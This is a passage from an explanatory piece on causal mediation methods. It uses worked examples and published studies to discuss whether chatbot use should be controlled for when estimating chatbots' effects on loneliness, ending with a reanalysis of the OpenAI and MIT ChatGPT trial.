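Zhou and Wodtke (2018), in *A Regression-with-Residuals Method for Estimating Controlled Direct Effects*, list two conditions for estimating a controlled direct effect. The first is that no unmeasured variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, which randomly assigning the chatbot version ensures. The second is that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator, here minutes of use, and the outcome, after accounting for the treatment and the measured variables. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because people still choose how long they use the chatbot.

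For example, a breakup during the trial would violate this assumption. Robins and Greenland showed that, without special assumptions, randomising the exposure alone does not separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person tries both treatments in turn.

A second kind of common cause is hard to adjust for even when researchers measure it, because the chatbot version itself affects it. Suppose that after a week, people with the warmer version feel more attached to it, and this attachment makes them talk longer and feel lonelier. Zhou and Wodtke call such a variable an intermediate confounder. Leaving attachment out of the regression biases the estimated effect of minutes, while including it holds attachment fixed and so removes any effect of the version that runs through attachment but not through minutes. The controlled direct effect should include that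 effect, because "direct" here means only "not through minutes".

### The cross-world assumption

Estimating the natural effects requires a further assumption. For Ana, $Y(1, M(0))$ is her loneliness after a month with the warmer version at the five minutes a day she would have chosen with the plain one. A researcher could give her the warmer version and hold her to five minutes, but couldn't know that she would have chosen five with the plain version, because she never used it that month. Pearl notes that finding out would require testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible.

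To get around this, researchers assume that among people with the same baseline characteristics $X$,

$$Y(1, m) \perp M(0) \mid X.$$

This assumes that how lonely someone would be with the warmer version at $m$ minutes of use is unrelated to how long they would choose to talk to the plain version. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption, because the first quantity belongs to a world where the person has the warmer version and the second to a world where they have the plain one. Even a trial that randomised both version and minutes couldn't test it, because researchers couldn't observe both quantities in the same participant.

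Attachment makes the assumption hard to believe. People who attach easily to one version probably attach easily to the other. Their attachment to the plain version would affect $M(0)$, and their attachment to the warmer one would affect $Y(1, m)$, so the two are related. Measuring attachment during the trial doesn't solve this, because Imai and colleagues assume that the version doesn't affect any variable that influences both use and wellbeing. They call this an important limitation of their method. They also describe an alternative by the epidemiologist James Robins, which allows such variables if they are measured but requires the version's direct effect to be the same at every level of use. My invented example would fail that requirement because its effect, $-0.16 + 0.02m$, changes with use.

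Naimi and colleagues (2014) suggest that controlled direct effects may serve public health questions better, partly because of these assumptions. For a policy that would set everyone's use to one level, that seems right. For the company that wants to keep the warmth and lose the extra minutes, though, it isn't much help to hear what would happen if everybody talked for eight minutes. There are at least three ways to get closer to the company's question:

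- Give each user of the warmer version an amount of use drawn at random from what similar people choose with the plain one. *Identification and estimation of mediational effects of longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2024) describes such "interventional effects" as a way to study mediation under more reasonable assumptions. Nobody has to know what a particular person would have chosen.
- Look only at people whose use the version wouldn't change, as the statistician Donald Rubin proposed. In the four-type example these are Ben and Dan, and the effect on them is zero. Real data don't show who these people are, and Imai and colleagues point out that when the mediator is continuous, almost nobody may have exactly the same value under both treatments.
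- Build the version the company has in mind. If a warm tone and clingy goodbyes are separate features, engineers can keep one, drop the other and randomise the result. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* warns that this approach may fail when a treatment doesn't separate into components. If people stay because of the warm tone itself, no version has the tone without the extra minutes.

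### Sequential g-estimation

For the controlled direct effect, there is a practical way to handle attachment and other measured intermediate confounders. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, brought it from biostatistics to political science under the name sequential g-estimation. With linear models and no interactions, it has three steps:

1. Regress final loneliness on version, minutes, the baseline variables and the intermediate confounders. Keep only the slope on minutes.
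2. Multiply each person's minutes by that slope and subtract the result from their loneliness score. This "demediated" score no longer contains the effect of minutes.
3. Regress the demediated score on version and the baseline variables, leaving out minutes and the intermediate confounders. The coefficient on version is the controlled direct effect.

Adding attachment to the worked example shows why the last step leaves it out. Suppose the warmer version raises attachment by one unit. That version directly adds one minute of use a day, and each unit of attachment adds another, so $a$ is still 2. Each minute still adds 0.05 points of loneliness, but each unit of attachment now adds 0.06 points, however long the person talks. The total effect is $0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16$, and the controlled direct effect is 0.06.

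An analyst who regresses loneliness on version, minutes, earlier loneliness and attachment gets a coefficient of 0 for the version, because holding attachment fixed removes the 0.06. Dropping attachment doesn't fix this, because the slope on minutes then includes part of attachment's effect. If attachment varies within each group as much as the other unmeasured causes of use do, that slope rises from 0.05 to 0.08, and the version's coefficient is again $0.16 - 0.08 \times 2 = 0$. Sequential g-estimation takes the correct slope of 0.05 from the first regression, subtracts $0.05 \times 2 = 0.10$ from the 0.16 difference between the groups, and leaves 0.06.

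The slope from the first step is an estimate, so the standard error from ordinary software in the third step is too small. Researchers can correct this by bootstrapping the whole procedure, which means repeating all three steps on many resampled datasets, or by using a formula that Acharya and colleagues derived.

If the effect of minutes differs between versions, the first regression needs an interaction between version and minutes. The third step then gives the direct effect at zero minutes, which is meaningless here because a chatbot's tone can't affect people who don't use it. Subtracting a realistic value, such as 8, from everyone's minutes beforehand gives the direct effect at 8 minutes a day instead.

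In *Supplemental Information for Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016), Acharya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated studies of 500 people each. The treatment had no effect on the outcome by any route, but a third variable affected both the mediator and the outcome. The unadjusted regression and sequential g-estimation both correctly estimated zero effect on average, though sequential g-estimation was slightly noisier. Controlling for the mediator gave an estimate centred well away from zero, at about +0.35 according to a collider-bias calculation.

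Acharya and colleagues reanalysed a study by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn on whether countries where people's ancestors farmed with the plough have fewer women in politics today. The total effect was small and not statistically significant, but the coefficient on plough use doubled when the economists controlled for national income. They concluded that a negative direct effect and a positive effect through income were partly cancelling out. Income is the mediator, and factors such as civil conflict, oil wealth and a communist past may affect both income and women's share of political positions. Zhou and Wodtke used sequential g-estimation to account for these factors and estimated a direct effect of −8.64 percentage points at average income, with a standard error of 3.14.

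That estimate assumes that income has the same effect regardless of a country's oil wealth, conflicts and similar factors. When Zhou and Wodtke let the effect of income vary with oil revenue, the direct effect went from −8.64 to −12.76. A chatbot study could easily have the same problem, since an extra ten minutes may do more to someone who is already attached than to someone who isn't. Zhou and Wodtke's own method makes it easier to include such interactions. They regress each intermediate confounder on the treatment and baseline variables, then use the residuals in place of the original variables in a single outcome regression. The residuals still capture who is unusually attached, but not the attachment that the warmer version caused. Without such interactions, the two methods give identical answers.

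Neither method does anything about a common cause that nobody measured.

### Sensitivity analysis

Imai and colleagues offer a way to see how much an unmeasured common cause would matter. Take the two equations of the linear model, one for minutes and one for loneliness, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their error terms. If nothing unmeasured affects both, $\rho$ is 0. If lonelier people talk longer and the researchers didn't measure earlier loneliness, $\rho$ is positive. The indirect effect is then

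$$\frac{a\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left(\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

A researcher can estimate the other quantities by regressing loneliness and minutes separately on the version alone. The residuals have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\tilde\rho$. The researcher cannot estimate $\rho$, and so tries a range of values for it.

In the original worked example, with $U$ unmeasured and the noise in loneliness at 0.5 as before, $\sigma_1$ is about 0.56, $\sigma_2$ about 1.41 and $\tilde\rho$ about 0.38. The formula gives:

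| Assumed $\rho$ | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.26 (the truth) | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 0.38 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | −0.12 | +0.22 | +0.10 |

The same data fit every row equally well. Imai and colleagues prove that in this linear model, data from a trial that randomises only the treatment carry no information about $\rho$, so the indirect effect could be any number unless we make an assumption about $\rho$. The total effect is the same in every row because randomisation identifies it whatever the value of $\rho$.

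A correlation between error terms is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express $\rho^2$ as the share of the leftover variation in use that the missing variable explains, multiplied by the share it explains of the leftover variation in the outcome. Here, earlier loneliness explains half of the leftover variation in minutes and about 14% of the leftover variation in final loneliness, and $0.5 \times 0.14 \approx 0.26^2$. Researchers can compare these shares with those of the variables they measured. If age, depression and living alone together explain 3% of the variation in minutes, a missing variable that explains half would be surprising but possible.

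Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. They tested whether the public-order frame made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. Assuming $\rho = 0$, the indirect effect was −0.51 on a seven-point scale, out of a total effect of −0.54. It would stay negative unless $\rho$ were below −0.68. The most obvious missing variable was political ideology. Conservatives might well care more about order and be more tolerant of the Klan, which would make $\rho$ positive, so the indirect effect is probably negative.

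A chatbot study could be more sensitive to a missing variable. In the worked example, the most likely missing variable pushes $\rho$ in the direction that changes the answer, and a modest value of 0.26 is enough to reduce an apparent benefit of 0.20 to zero. The method also covers only common causes that precede treatment, so it wouldn't help with attachment that develops during the trial.

### What counts as equal use

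Even with perfect data on every common cause, researchers would still have to choose what to hold equal. Suppose that loneliness falls by 0.01 points for every 100 words exchanged per day and that nothing else about the chatbot matters. If voice conversations run at 100 words a minute and text conversations at 50, ten minutes a day means 1,000 words by voice and 500 by text. Voice then looks 0.05 points better than text at equal minutes, but no better at equal words. A team that can limit only minutes needs the comparison at equal minutes, while a psychologist studying whether hearing a voice helps people needs the one at equal words. Comparing people at equal numbers of messages could give a third answer, because spoken and typed messages may differ in length.

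A warmer version may also change what people talk about, for example by drawing them into discussing their problems late at night, which could affect sleep as well as mood. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) discusses this difficulty at Etsy, an online marketplace, where changing one recommendation module can alter what users do on many other pages. An intervention that changes many variables at once is called a "fat hand". If those variables affect one another and the researcher measures only some of them, the usual assumptions for separating direct and indirect effects can fail. A researcher who holds only minutes fixed counts every other change as part of the "direct" effect.

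Writing $Y(t, m)$ also assumes that only the number of minutes matters, not how use came to equal $m$. Imai and colleagues note that the notation fails if people respond differently to an assigned level of the mediator than to the same level when it arises naturally. That seems quite likely for chatbots. Someone who gets bored and stops after five minutes may go and call a friend, but someone the app cuts off after five minutes, halfway through describing a bad day, may feel worse than if they had never started. Regression data come mostly from people who stopped by choice, so they may not show how people would respond to being cut off by the regulator's limit.

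A cap is also not the same thing as a fixed amount, because it leaves light users alone. In the four-type example, the version affects loneliness only through minutes, so the controlled direct effect is zero at every level of use. Now cap use at ten minutes a day. Cara would have talked to the warmer version for 15 minutes and now stops at ten, which is what she would have spent with the plain one, so the version no longer affects her. But Ana goes from five minutes with the plain version to ten with the warmer one, and the cap never touches her. She still ends up 0.2 points lonelier, and the average effect is +0.05, half of the original harm. A regulator who relied on the controlled direct effect would have expected none. The quantity that matches the policy is

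$$E[Y(1, \min(M(1), 10)) - Y(0, \min(M(0), 10))],$$

and it equals the controlled direct effect only if everyone would reach the cap with either version. A cap of five minutes would do that in this example.

### When the direct effect is good and the total effect is bad

Suppose the warmer version lowers loneliness by 0.05 points at any given number of minutes ($d = -0.05$), and the rest of the worked example stays the same. A researcher who measured every common cause would correctly report that the warmer version is better for people at equal use. But the two extra minutes a day add 0.10 points, so the total effect is +0.05, and people who get the warmer version end up lonelier.

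The effects can also cancel. With $d = -0.10$ the total effect would be zero, and a researcher might conclude that the extra minutes did nothing. Imai and colleagues therefore criticise a popular method of mediation analysis in which researchers look for an indirect effect only after finding a total one.

Which estimate to use depends on whether anyone will hold use fixed. A clinic that offers one ten-minute session a day can choose the warmer version based on its direct effect, since its patients, like the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study, have a set schedule whichever version they get. A company with an open-ended app can't do this unless it also keeps people from staying longer. In this example, the direct benefit of 0.05 points offsets the harm from only one of the two extra minutes a day that the warmer version adds.

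## The case for treating use as a confounder

The argument for leaving use out of the regression depends on random assignment. Outside trials, people choose their own chatbot and features, and those who choose a companion chatbot may already have been chatting more or feeling lonelier. If so, leaving use out also biases the estimate.

Suppose an app adds a companion mode that anyone can switch on. Half of the app's users were already heavy users, and 80% of the heavy users switch it on, compared with 20% of the light users. Without companion mode, heavy users would average 2.6 on the loneliness scale and light users 2.0. The mode lowers loneliness by 0.1 for anyone who switches it on.

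| | Heavy users before | Light users before | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion mode on | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.38 |
| Companion mode off | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.12 |
| Difference | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.26 |

People with companion mode on are 0.26 points lonelier on average than people with it off, even though it helped every one of them. Most of them were already heavy users, while most people who left it off were light users. Comparing people with the mode on and off separately among heavy and light users gives the right answer. An analyst who never adjusts for use would wrongly report that the feature makes people lonelier.

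Earlier use can confound the comparison even if it doesn't cause loneliness. Perhaps people who live alone chat more and are lonelier for other reasons, and the app promotes companion mode to whoever chats most. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a variable can remove confounding even if the variable isn't a common cause, as long as it blocks the path from the common cause. If living alone affects who gets companion mode only through earlier use, adjusting for earlier use removes this confounding without data on living arrangements.

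### Use before treatment and use during it

The adjustment works in this example because the minutes were recorded before companion mode existed. If the company kept only minutes from the month after its introduction, its analyst would have to treat them as a stand-in for earlier use. This is one of the cases where Rosenbaum thought adjusting for a post-treatment variable might be advisable.

Adjusting for earlier use is usually safe, but Cinelli and colleagues' guide gives two exceptions. Random assignment rules out both, but they matter when people choose their own treatment.

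The first is called M-bias, after the shape of its diagram. Suppose enthusiasm for new technology makes people both chat a lot and switch on companion mode, while having many empty evenings makes people both chat a lot and become lonelier. If earlier use affects neither the choice of mode nor later loneliness, the unadjusted comparison is unbiased. Adjusting for earlier use makes companion mode look better than it is, because among equally heavy users, the enthusiasts tend to have fewer empty evenings.

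This bias is often small. If each of the four links has a standardised strength of 0.5, adjusting moves the estimate by

$$-\frac{0.5^4}{1-0.5^4} \approx -0.07$$

standard deviations. Failing to adjust for a real confounder with two links of the same strength moves it by $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If earlier use is part of an M-shaped diagram and also affects later loneliness, both choices leave some bias. Cinelli and colleagues say that only further assumptions can settle which is smaller, and they suggest a sensitivity analysis.

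The other exception is bias amplification. Suppose the company gives companion mode mainly to its heaviest users, but earlier use has no other connection with loneliness. An unmeasured confounder, such as low mood, also affects who has the mode. In a linear model, controlling for earlier use multiplies the bias from low mood by $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in treatment that earlier use explains. If that share is half, the bias doubles. This happens because the control removes variation in treatment that wasn't causing bias, so low mood accounts for more of what is left. In practice, earlier use probably does have some connection with loneliness, so adjusting for it would remove one bias while enlarging another. Adjusting is likely to be worthwhile when earlier use is a strong confounder and the others are weak.

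Earlier use can also help show whom a chatbot affects most. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people stopped using AI. The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they had been spending with AI each day.

### A matched study of Replika users on Reddit

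Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to adjust for earlier differences on a large scale. They found Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" (a companion app) and compared their writing from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and general users from forums about films and cute animals.

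They used each person's characteristics before that first post to estimate the probability that the person was a Replika user, and then compared people with similar probabilities. The characteristics included how often the person posted, the words they used, and how many of their posts showed signs of loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts or grief. This left 1,984 Replika users, between 5,849 and 6,770 people in two of the comparison groups, and 5,657 in the voice-assistant group. The researchers had no record of how much anyone used Replika, so they couldn't hold it fixed. Doing so would have been a mistake anyway, because they wanted to measure the effect of taking up a companion, including all the hours people then spent with it.

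They also subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. The table gives the extra change among Replika users in the share of posts that a classifier flagged, in percentage points.

| Compared with people who posted about | Loneliness | Depression | Suicidal thoughts |
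|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | +0.58 | +1.28 | +1.39 |
| Voice assistants | +0.58 | +1.83 | +0.95 |
| Films and animals | +0.44 | +1.67 | +0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant and in the direction of harm. The comparison with users of other chatbots rules out the explanation that people who try new AI products were all becoming more distressed at the time.

It's less clear that Replika caused the difference. Some people may have used Replika for months before first posting in a Replika forum, in which case the "before" characteristics already reflect some of its effects. Also, only the year after that first post includes people's posts about Replika. Someone who explains in a Replika forum why they wanted a companion may well use words that the classifier associates with loneliness, even if they are no lonelier than before.

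The matching could also have created part of the gap. On the study's measure of average change, lonely language rose by 0.03 among Replika users and fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. To match a distressed group, researchers have to pick ordinary users whose writing was unusually distressed that year, and people picked for an unusually bad year tend to look better the next. Matching also left some differences between the groups. The largest difference on any characteristic fell from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under Yuan and colleagues' limit of 0.25.

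Finally, a bereavement could lead someone to try Replika a week later and to write sadder posts for a year, and their posting history would not show the bereavement. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such events.

### When use is the exposure

In a study of whether people who use a chatbot more become lonelier, use is the treatment. The obvious problem is reverse causation, since people may use the chatbot more because they are lonely.

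A small model shows how misleading this can be. Let $M$ be use and $Y$ loneliness, with both measured in the same survey:

$$Y = bM + n, \qquad M = cY + e.$$

Use changes loneliness by $b$, and loneliness changes use by $c$. Everything else that affects them is in $n$ and $e$, which are unrelated and have variance 1. Solving the two equations and regressing loneliness on use gives a slope of

$$\frac{b+c}{1+c^2}.$$

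If chatting makes people slightly less lonely ($b = -0.1$) and loneliness makes them chat more ($c = 0.3$), the slope from regressing loneliness on use is about +0.18, so heavy users look lonelier even though chatting helps them. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports a one-time survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10, p = 0.04), while those who used the chatbot more often were not significantly lonelier (0.05, p = 0.29). Session length no longer significantly predicted loneliness (a coefficient of 0.06, p = 0.13) in a regression that also included social network size, problematic chatbot use, neuroticism, agreeableness, age, sex, and how socially attractive people found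 the chatbot and someone close to them.

All of those controls came from the same survey as loneliness, but neuroticism and agreeableness are fairly stable, so it's still reasonable to treat them as confounders. Problematic use is a worse choice because long sessions may lead to it, and Liu and colleagues analysed it as a mediator. Loneliness may also lead to it, and Cinelli and colleagues warn against controlling for effects of the outcome. Network size could be a cause or a consequence of chatting, since people with few friends may turn to a chatbot, and people absorbed in a chatbot may see less of their friends. Liu and colleagues say the direction is unclear.

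So the 0.06 is hard to interpret as either a total or a direct effect. It is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.039 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Because that interval includes the original 0.10, the survey doesn't show that the controls explained the association away.

Repeated surveys help because someone's loneliness in March can't result from their chatting in July. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice and adjusted for earlier use, earlier wellbeing, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the chatbot. More intensive use in the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). The significant association ran through use in the second survey (−0.03, p = 0.025).

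Neither association is conclusive. The direct association has a clear order in time, but it holds later use fixed, and continued use is one of the main ways earlier use could affect someone a year later. The association through later use relies on use and wellbeing measured in the same survey, so people may have used the app more because their wellbeing had fallen.

With more than two surveys, researchers can look for effects in both directions. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in four countries for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study had 2,149 participants and four surveys, four months apart, and that 979 people completed all four. The surveys asked about social uses of chatbots, such as regular conversation or advice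 on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people reported some social use.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to make more social use of chatbots four months later, and that increased use in turn predicted more isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to use is therefore more consistent across the two measures than the evidence that use leads to loneliness. They urge caution about both because their analyses were exploratory.

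They also asked about major life events. A breakup could plausibly make people both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots, but according to Hedrih, people who had been through one felt less connected four months later and didn't use chatbots more. However, surveys four months apart could easily miss an increase in use that lasted only a few weeks.

In data like these, loneliness causes later chatbot use and may also result from earlier use, so it is as hard to control for as attachment was in the case for comparing people at equal use. Similarly, when the treatment is a feature that people can switch on and off, use can both affect whether they switch it on later and result from having had it on earlier.

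### When use is both a mediator and a confounder

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) addresses this problem with an example from HIV treatment. Doctors are more likely to start the drug AZT when a patient's count of CD4 immune cells is low, and a low count also predicts death. The count is therefore a confounder, but it is also a mediator because AZT changes it. The paper shows that ordinary regression can give a biased estimate of AZT's effect whether or not it includes the count.

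In a hypothetical chatbot version, 2,000 people can have companion mode on or off in each of two weeks. A coin flip decides each person's setting for the first week. After that week, 60% of the people who had it on are heavy users, compared with 40% of those who had it off. Everyone then chooses a setting for the second week, and 75% of heavy users choose companion mode, compared with 25% of light users. Being a heavy user after week 1 raises loneliness at the end by 1 point, and nothing else affects it.

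| Week 1 | Use after week 1 | People | On in week 2 | Off in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Heavy | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| On | Light | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Off | Heavy | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Off | Light | 600 | 150 | 450 |

The estimand is the difference in average loneliness between everyone having companion mode on in both weeks and everyone having it off in both. Heavy users would make up 60% of people if it were on throughout and 40% if it were off. The true effect is therefore $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$ points.

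**Ignoring use** overstates the effect of companion mode. Of the 550 people who had it on in both weeks, 450 (82%) were heavy users. Of the 550 who never had it on, 100 (18%) were. The difference, 0.64, is more than three times the true effect. A regression on the two weekly settings would attribute 0.48 of that to the second week, when companion mode had no effect and people who were already heavy users were more likely to turn it on.

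Heavy users all have one extra point of loneliness, whatever their settings, and light users have none, so comparing people with equal use gives an effect of 0. Adjusting for use this way removes the confounding in week 2, but it also removes the real effect in week 1.

The true answer lies between these two estimates here, but that isn't guaranteed, so reporting both doesn't give a reliable range.

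**Inverse probability weighting.** This method gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the setting they actually had, given their use beforehand. A heavy user had a 0.75 chance of choosing companion mode in week 2, so each one who did gets a weight of $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$. A light user had a 0.25 chance, so each one who chose it gets a weight of 4. (The coin flip gave everyone the same chance in week 1, so that week's probability makes no difference to the averages.)

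| Group | Actual people | Weight | Weighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, heavy use | 450 | 1.33 | 600 |
| Always on, light use | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Never on, heavy use | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Never on, light use | 450 | 1.33 | 600 |

In the weighted data, 60% of the always-on group and 40% of the never-on group are heavy users. The difference is 0.20, as it should be. Robins and colleagues call the weighted data a pseudopopulation, in which use no longer predicts who has companion mode in week 2, but companion mode in week 1 still affects use. The analyst adjusts for use without comparing people with equal use.

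**The g-formula.** This gets the same answer by averaging predicted outcomes. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two settings and $m$ for use after week 1. Then

$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_m E[Y \mid a_1, m, a_2]\,P(m \mid a_1).$$

For always on, this is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, and for never on it is $1 \times 0.4 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.4$. The two results differ by 0.20 because the g-formula uses the mix of heavy and light users that each first-week setting produces, whereas ordinary adjustment would use the same mix for both calculations.

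### Marginal structural models and what they assume

With two weeks there are only four possible sequences of settings. With twelve weeks there are 4,096, and most of them would have few or no people. Researchers therefore specify a marginal structural model, which describes how the average potential outcome depends on the sequence. For two weeks it could be

$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \beta_2 a_2.$$

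"Structural" refers to the potential outcomes, and "marginal" means that the model describes their averages across the population. A weighted regression of loneliness on the two settings estimates the model, and in the example gives $\beta_1 = 0.20$ and $\beta_2 = 0$ (apart from chance). For a longer study, Robins and colleagues suggest a simpler model, such as one where the effect depends only on the total dose. In the example, that model gives 0.10 points for each week of companion mode, which is correct for the difference between always on and never on but wrong for the effect of either week alone.

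The weights multiply over time, so after many weeks a few people can dominate the analysis. Robins and colleagues strongly recommend stabilised weights, which put the probability of each setting given only past settings on top:

$$sw = \prod_k \frac{P(A_k \mid \text{past settings})}{P(A_k \mid \text{past settings, past use and other confounders})}.$$

Stabilising changes the weights in the always-on group from 1.33 and 4 to 0.73 and 2.2 without changing the answer. Weighting also works when the treatment is minutes of use and the confounder is loneliness, as in Folk and Dunn's study, but stabilising is then essential because minutes are continuous. Weighting can also correct for dropout if the people who remain are weighted according to how likely they were to stay. Zhang and colleagues' study would need some correction for dropout, since heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were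 less likely to return for the second survey. They used a Heckman selection model instead of weighting.

Weighting also requires people with every history to have some chance of each setting. If all heavy users chose companion mode in week 2, the never-on group would contain no heavy users, and weighting could not make up for their absence. If 99% did, each heavy user who left it off would count as 100 people. Robins and colleagues give the example of factory workers, who can't be exposed to a chemical at work while they are off sick. Similarly, someone who deletes the app after week 1 can't have companion mode on in week 2. For studies where some people can't be exposed, Robins and colleagues recommend g-estimation, the family of methods that sequential g-estimation comes from.

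The probabilities in the weights also have to be right. Each time people choose a setting, the analyst must have measured everything that affects both that choice and later loneliness. For chatbots, this measurement is the hardest requirement to meet, because a company's logs record settings and minutes but not how people feel, and feeling low is a plausible reason to switch on a companion.

Suppose that half of the people in the example are in a low mood after week 1, for reasons unrelated to companion mode or use, and that this adds 0.5 points to their final loneliness. Among heavy users, 90% of those in a low mood choose companion mode in week 2, compared with 60% of the rest. Among light users, the figures are 40% and 10%. The averages for heavy and light users are still 75% and 25%, so an analyst who knows only about use would calculate the same weights as before. But people in a low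 mood now make up 68% of the weighted always-on group and 32% of the never-on group. The estimate is $0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.38$, nearly twice the true effect, and the analyst could not detect the error from the company's logs.

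## Did the control change the answer? The OpenAI and MIT trial of ChatGPT

In OpenAI and MIT's trial of ChatGPT, researchers randomly assigned people to type or talk to the chatbot. The people who talked used it for longer, and the analysis controlled for that time. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice looked better for people than text. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

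The tables in the March version are detailed enough to estimate how much of the voice finding came from controlling for use. They also suggest a second problem, in the standard errors, that could have made small differences look significant.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited American adults online, gave each a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, they analysed the 981 who finished the study and followed its rules.

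Each account had one of three modalities: text only, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice. OpenAI instructed the neutral voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". People in the voice groups could still type.

The researchers also randomised what people talked about. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal prompt, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the three modalities with the three tasks gave nine groups of about 109 people each.

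There were four outcomes, all from questionnaires:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- socialising, from 0 to 5, based on how many relatives and friends people see, confide in and could ask for help
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use of the chatbot, from 1 to 5

A higher score is worse for everything except socialising.

Before the trial, the researchers registered two questions: whether the engaging voice would lead to different scores from text or the neutral voice, and whether personal conversations would lead to different scores from the other tasks. Both questions were about total effects, because neither was limited to comparing people with equal use.

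The modality changed how much people used ChatGPT, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Even so, every regression table in the March version controls for average daily minutes. The main regressions also control for the task, age, gender and an earlier score on the same outcome. Both voices had significantly better results than text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* repeats this finding with the words "when controlling for usage duration".

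Fang and colleagues then looked for reasons text might be worse. A language model classified 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and they suggested that the more emotional text conversations might encourage people to rely on the chatbot. That could be true, but it explains a difference between people who used the chatbot the same amount, and there is less to explain if the groups differed little as randomised.

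### What happens without the control

The least-squares identity gives the unadjusted difference from the adjusted difference, the slope on use and the difference in use. The March version reports the adjusted difference and the slope directly. It measures use in standard deviations, so the difference in use has to be converted from minutes.

The paper's own test puts the engaging voice 1.87 minutes a day above text, with an interval from 1.40 to 2.34. (The two averages imply 1.81, so one of the figures is slightly off.) For this kind of interval, known as Tukey's, the distance from the middle to either end depends on the standard deviation of use within groups, $s$, and the number of people per group, here about 327:

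$$0.47 \approx 3.31 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{327}}, \qquad s \approx 2.6 \text{ minutes}.$$

Adding the differences between the groups brings the standard deviation across everyone to about 2.7 minutes. The engaging voice therefore added about 0.70 standard deviations of use over text, and the neutral voice about 0.47. For loneliness with the engaging voice, the identity gives

$$-0.034 + 0.034 \times 0.70 \approx -0.01.$$

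The table does the same for the other outcomes. The "without use" columns are approximations calculated from rounded figures, and Fang and colleagues did not publish these approximations.

| Outcome | Slope on use | Engaging voice, published | Engaging voice, without use | Neutral voice, published | Neutral voice, without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.034 | −0.034 | −0.01 | −0.040 | −0.02 |
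| Emotional dependence | +0.106 | −0.114 | −0.04 | −0.074 | −0.02 |
| Problematic use | +0.040 | −0.041 | −0.01 | −0.029 | −0.01 |
| Socialising | −0.054 | +0.030 | −0.01 | +0.012 | −0.01 |

About two thirds of the engaging voice's apparent benefit for loneliness, dependence and problematic use disappears. The small benefit for socialising changes sign. The result doesn't depend much on the conversion. If the standard deviation of use were 3 minutes instead of 2.7, the figure for dependence would be −0.05 instead of −0.04.

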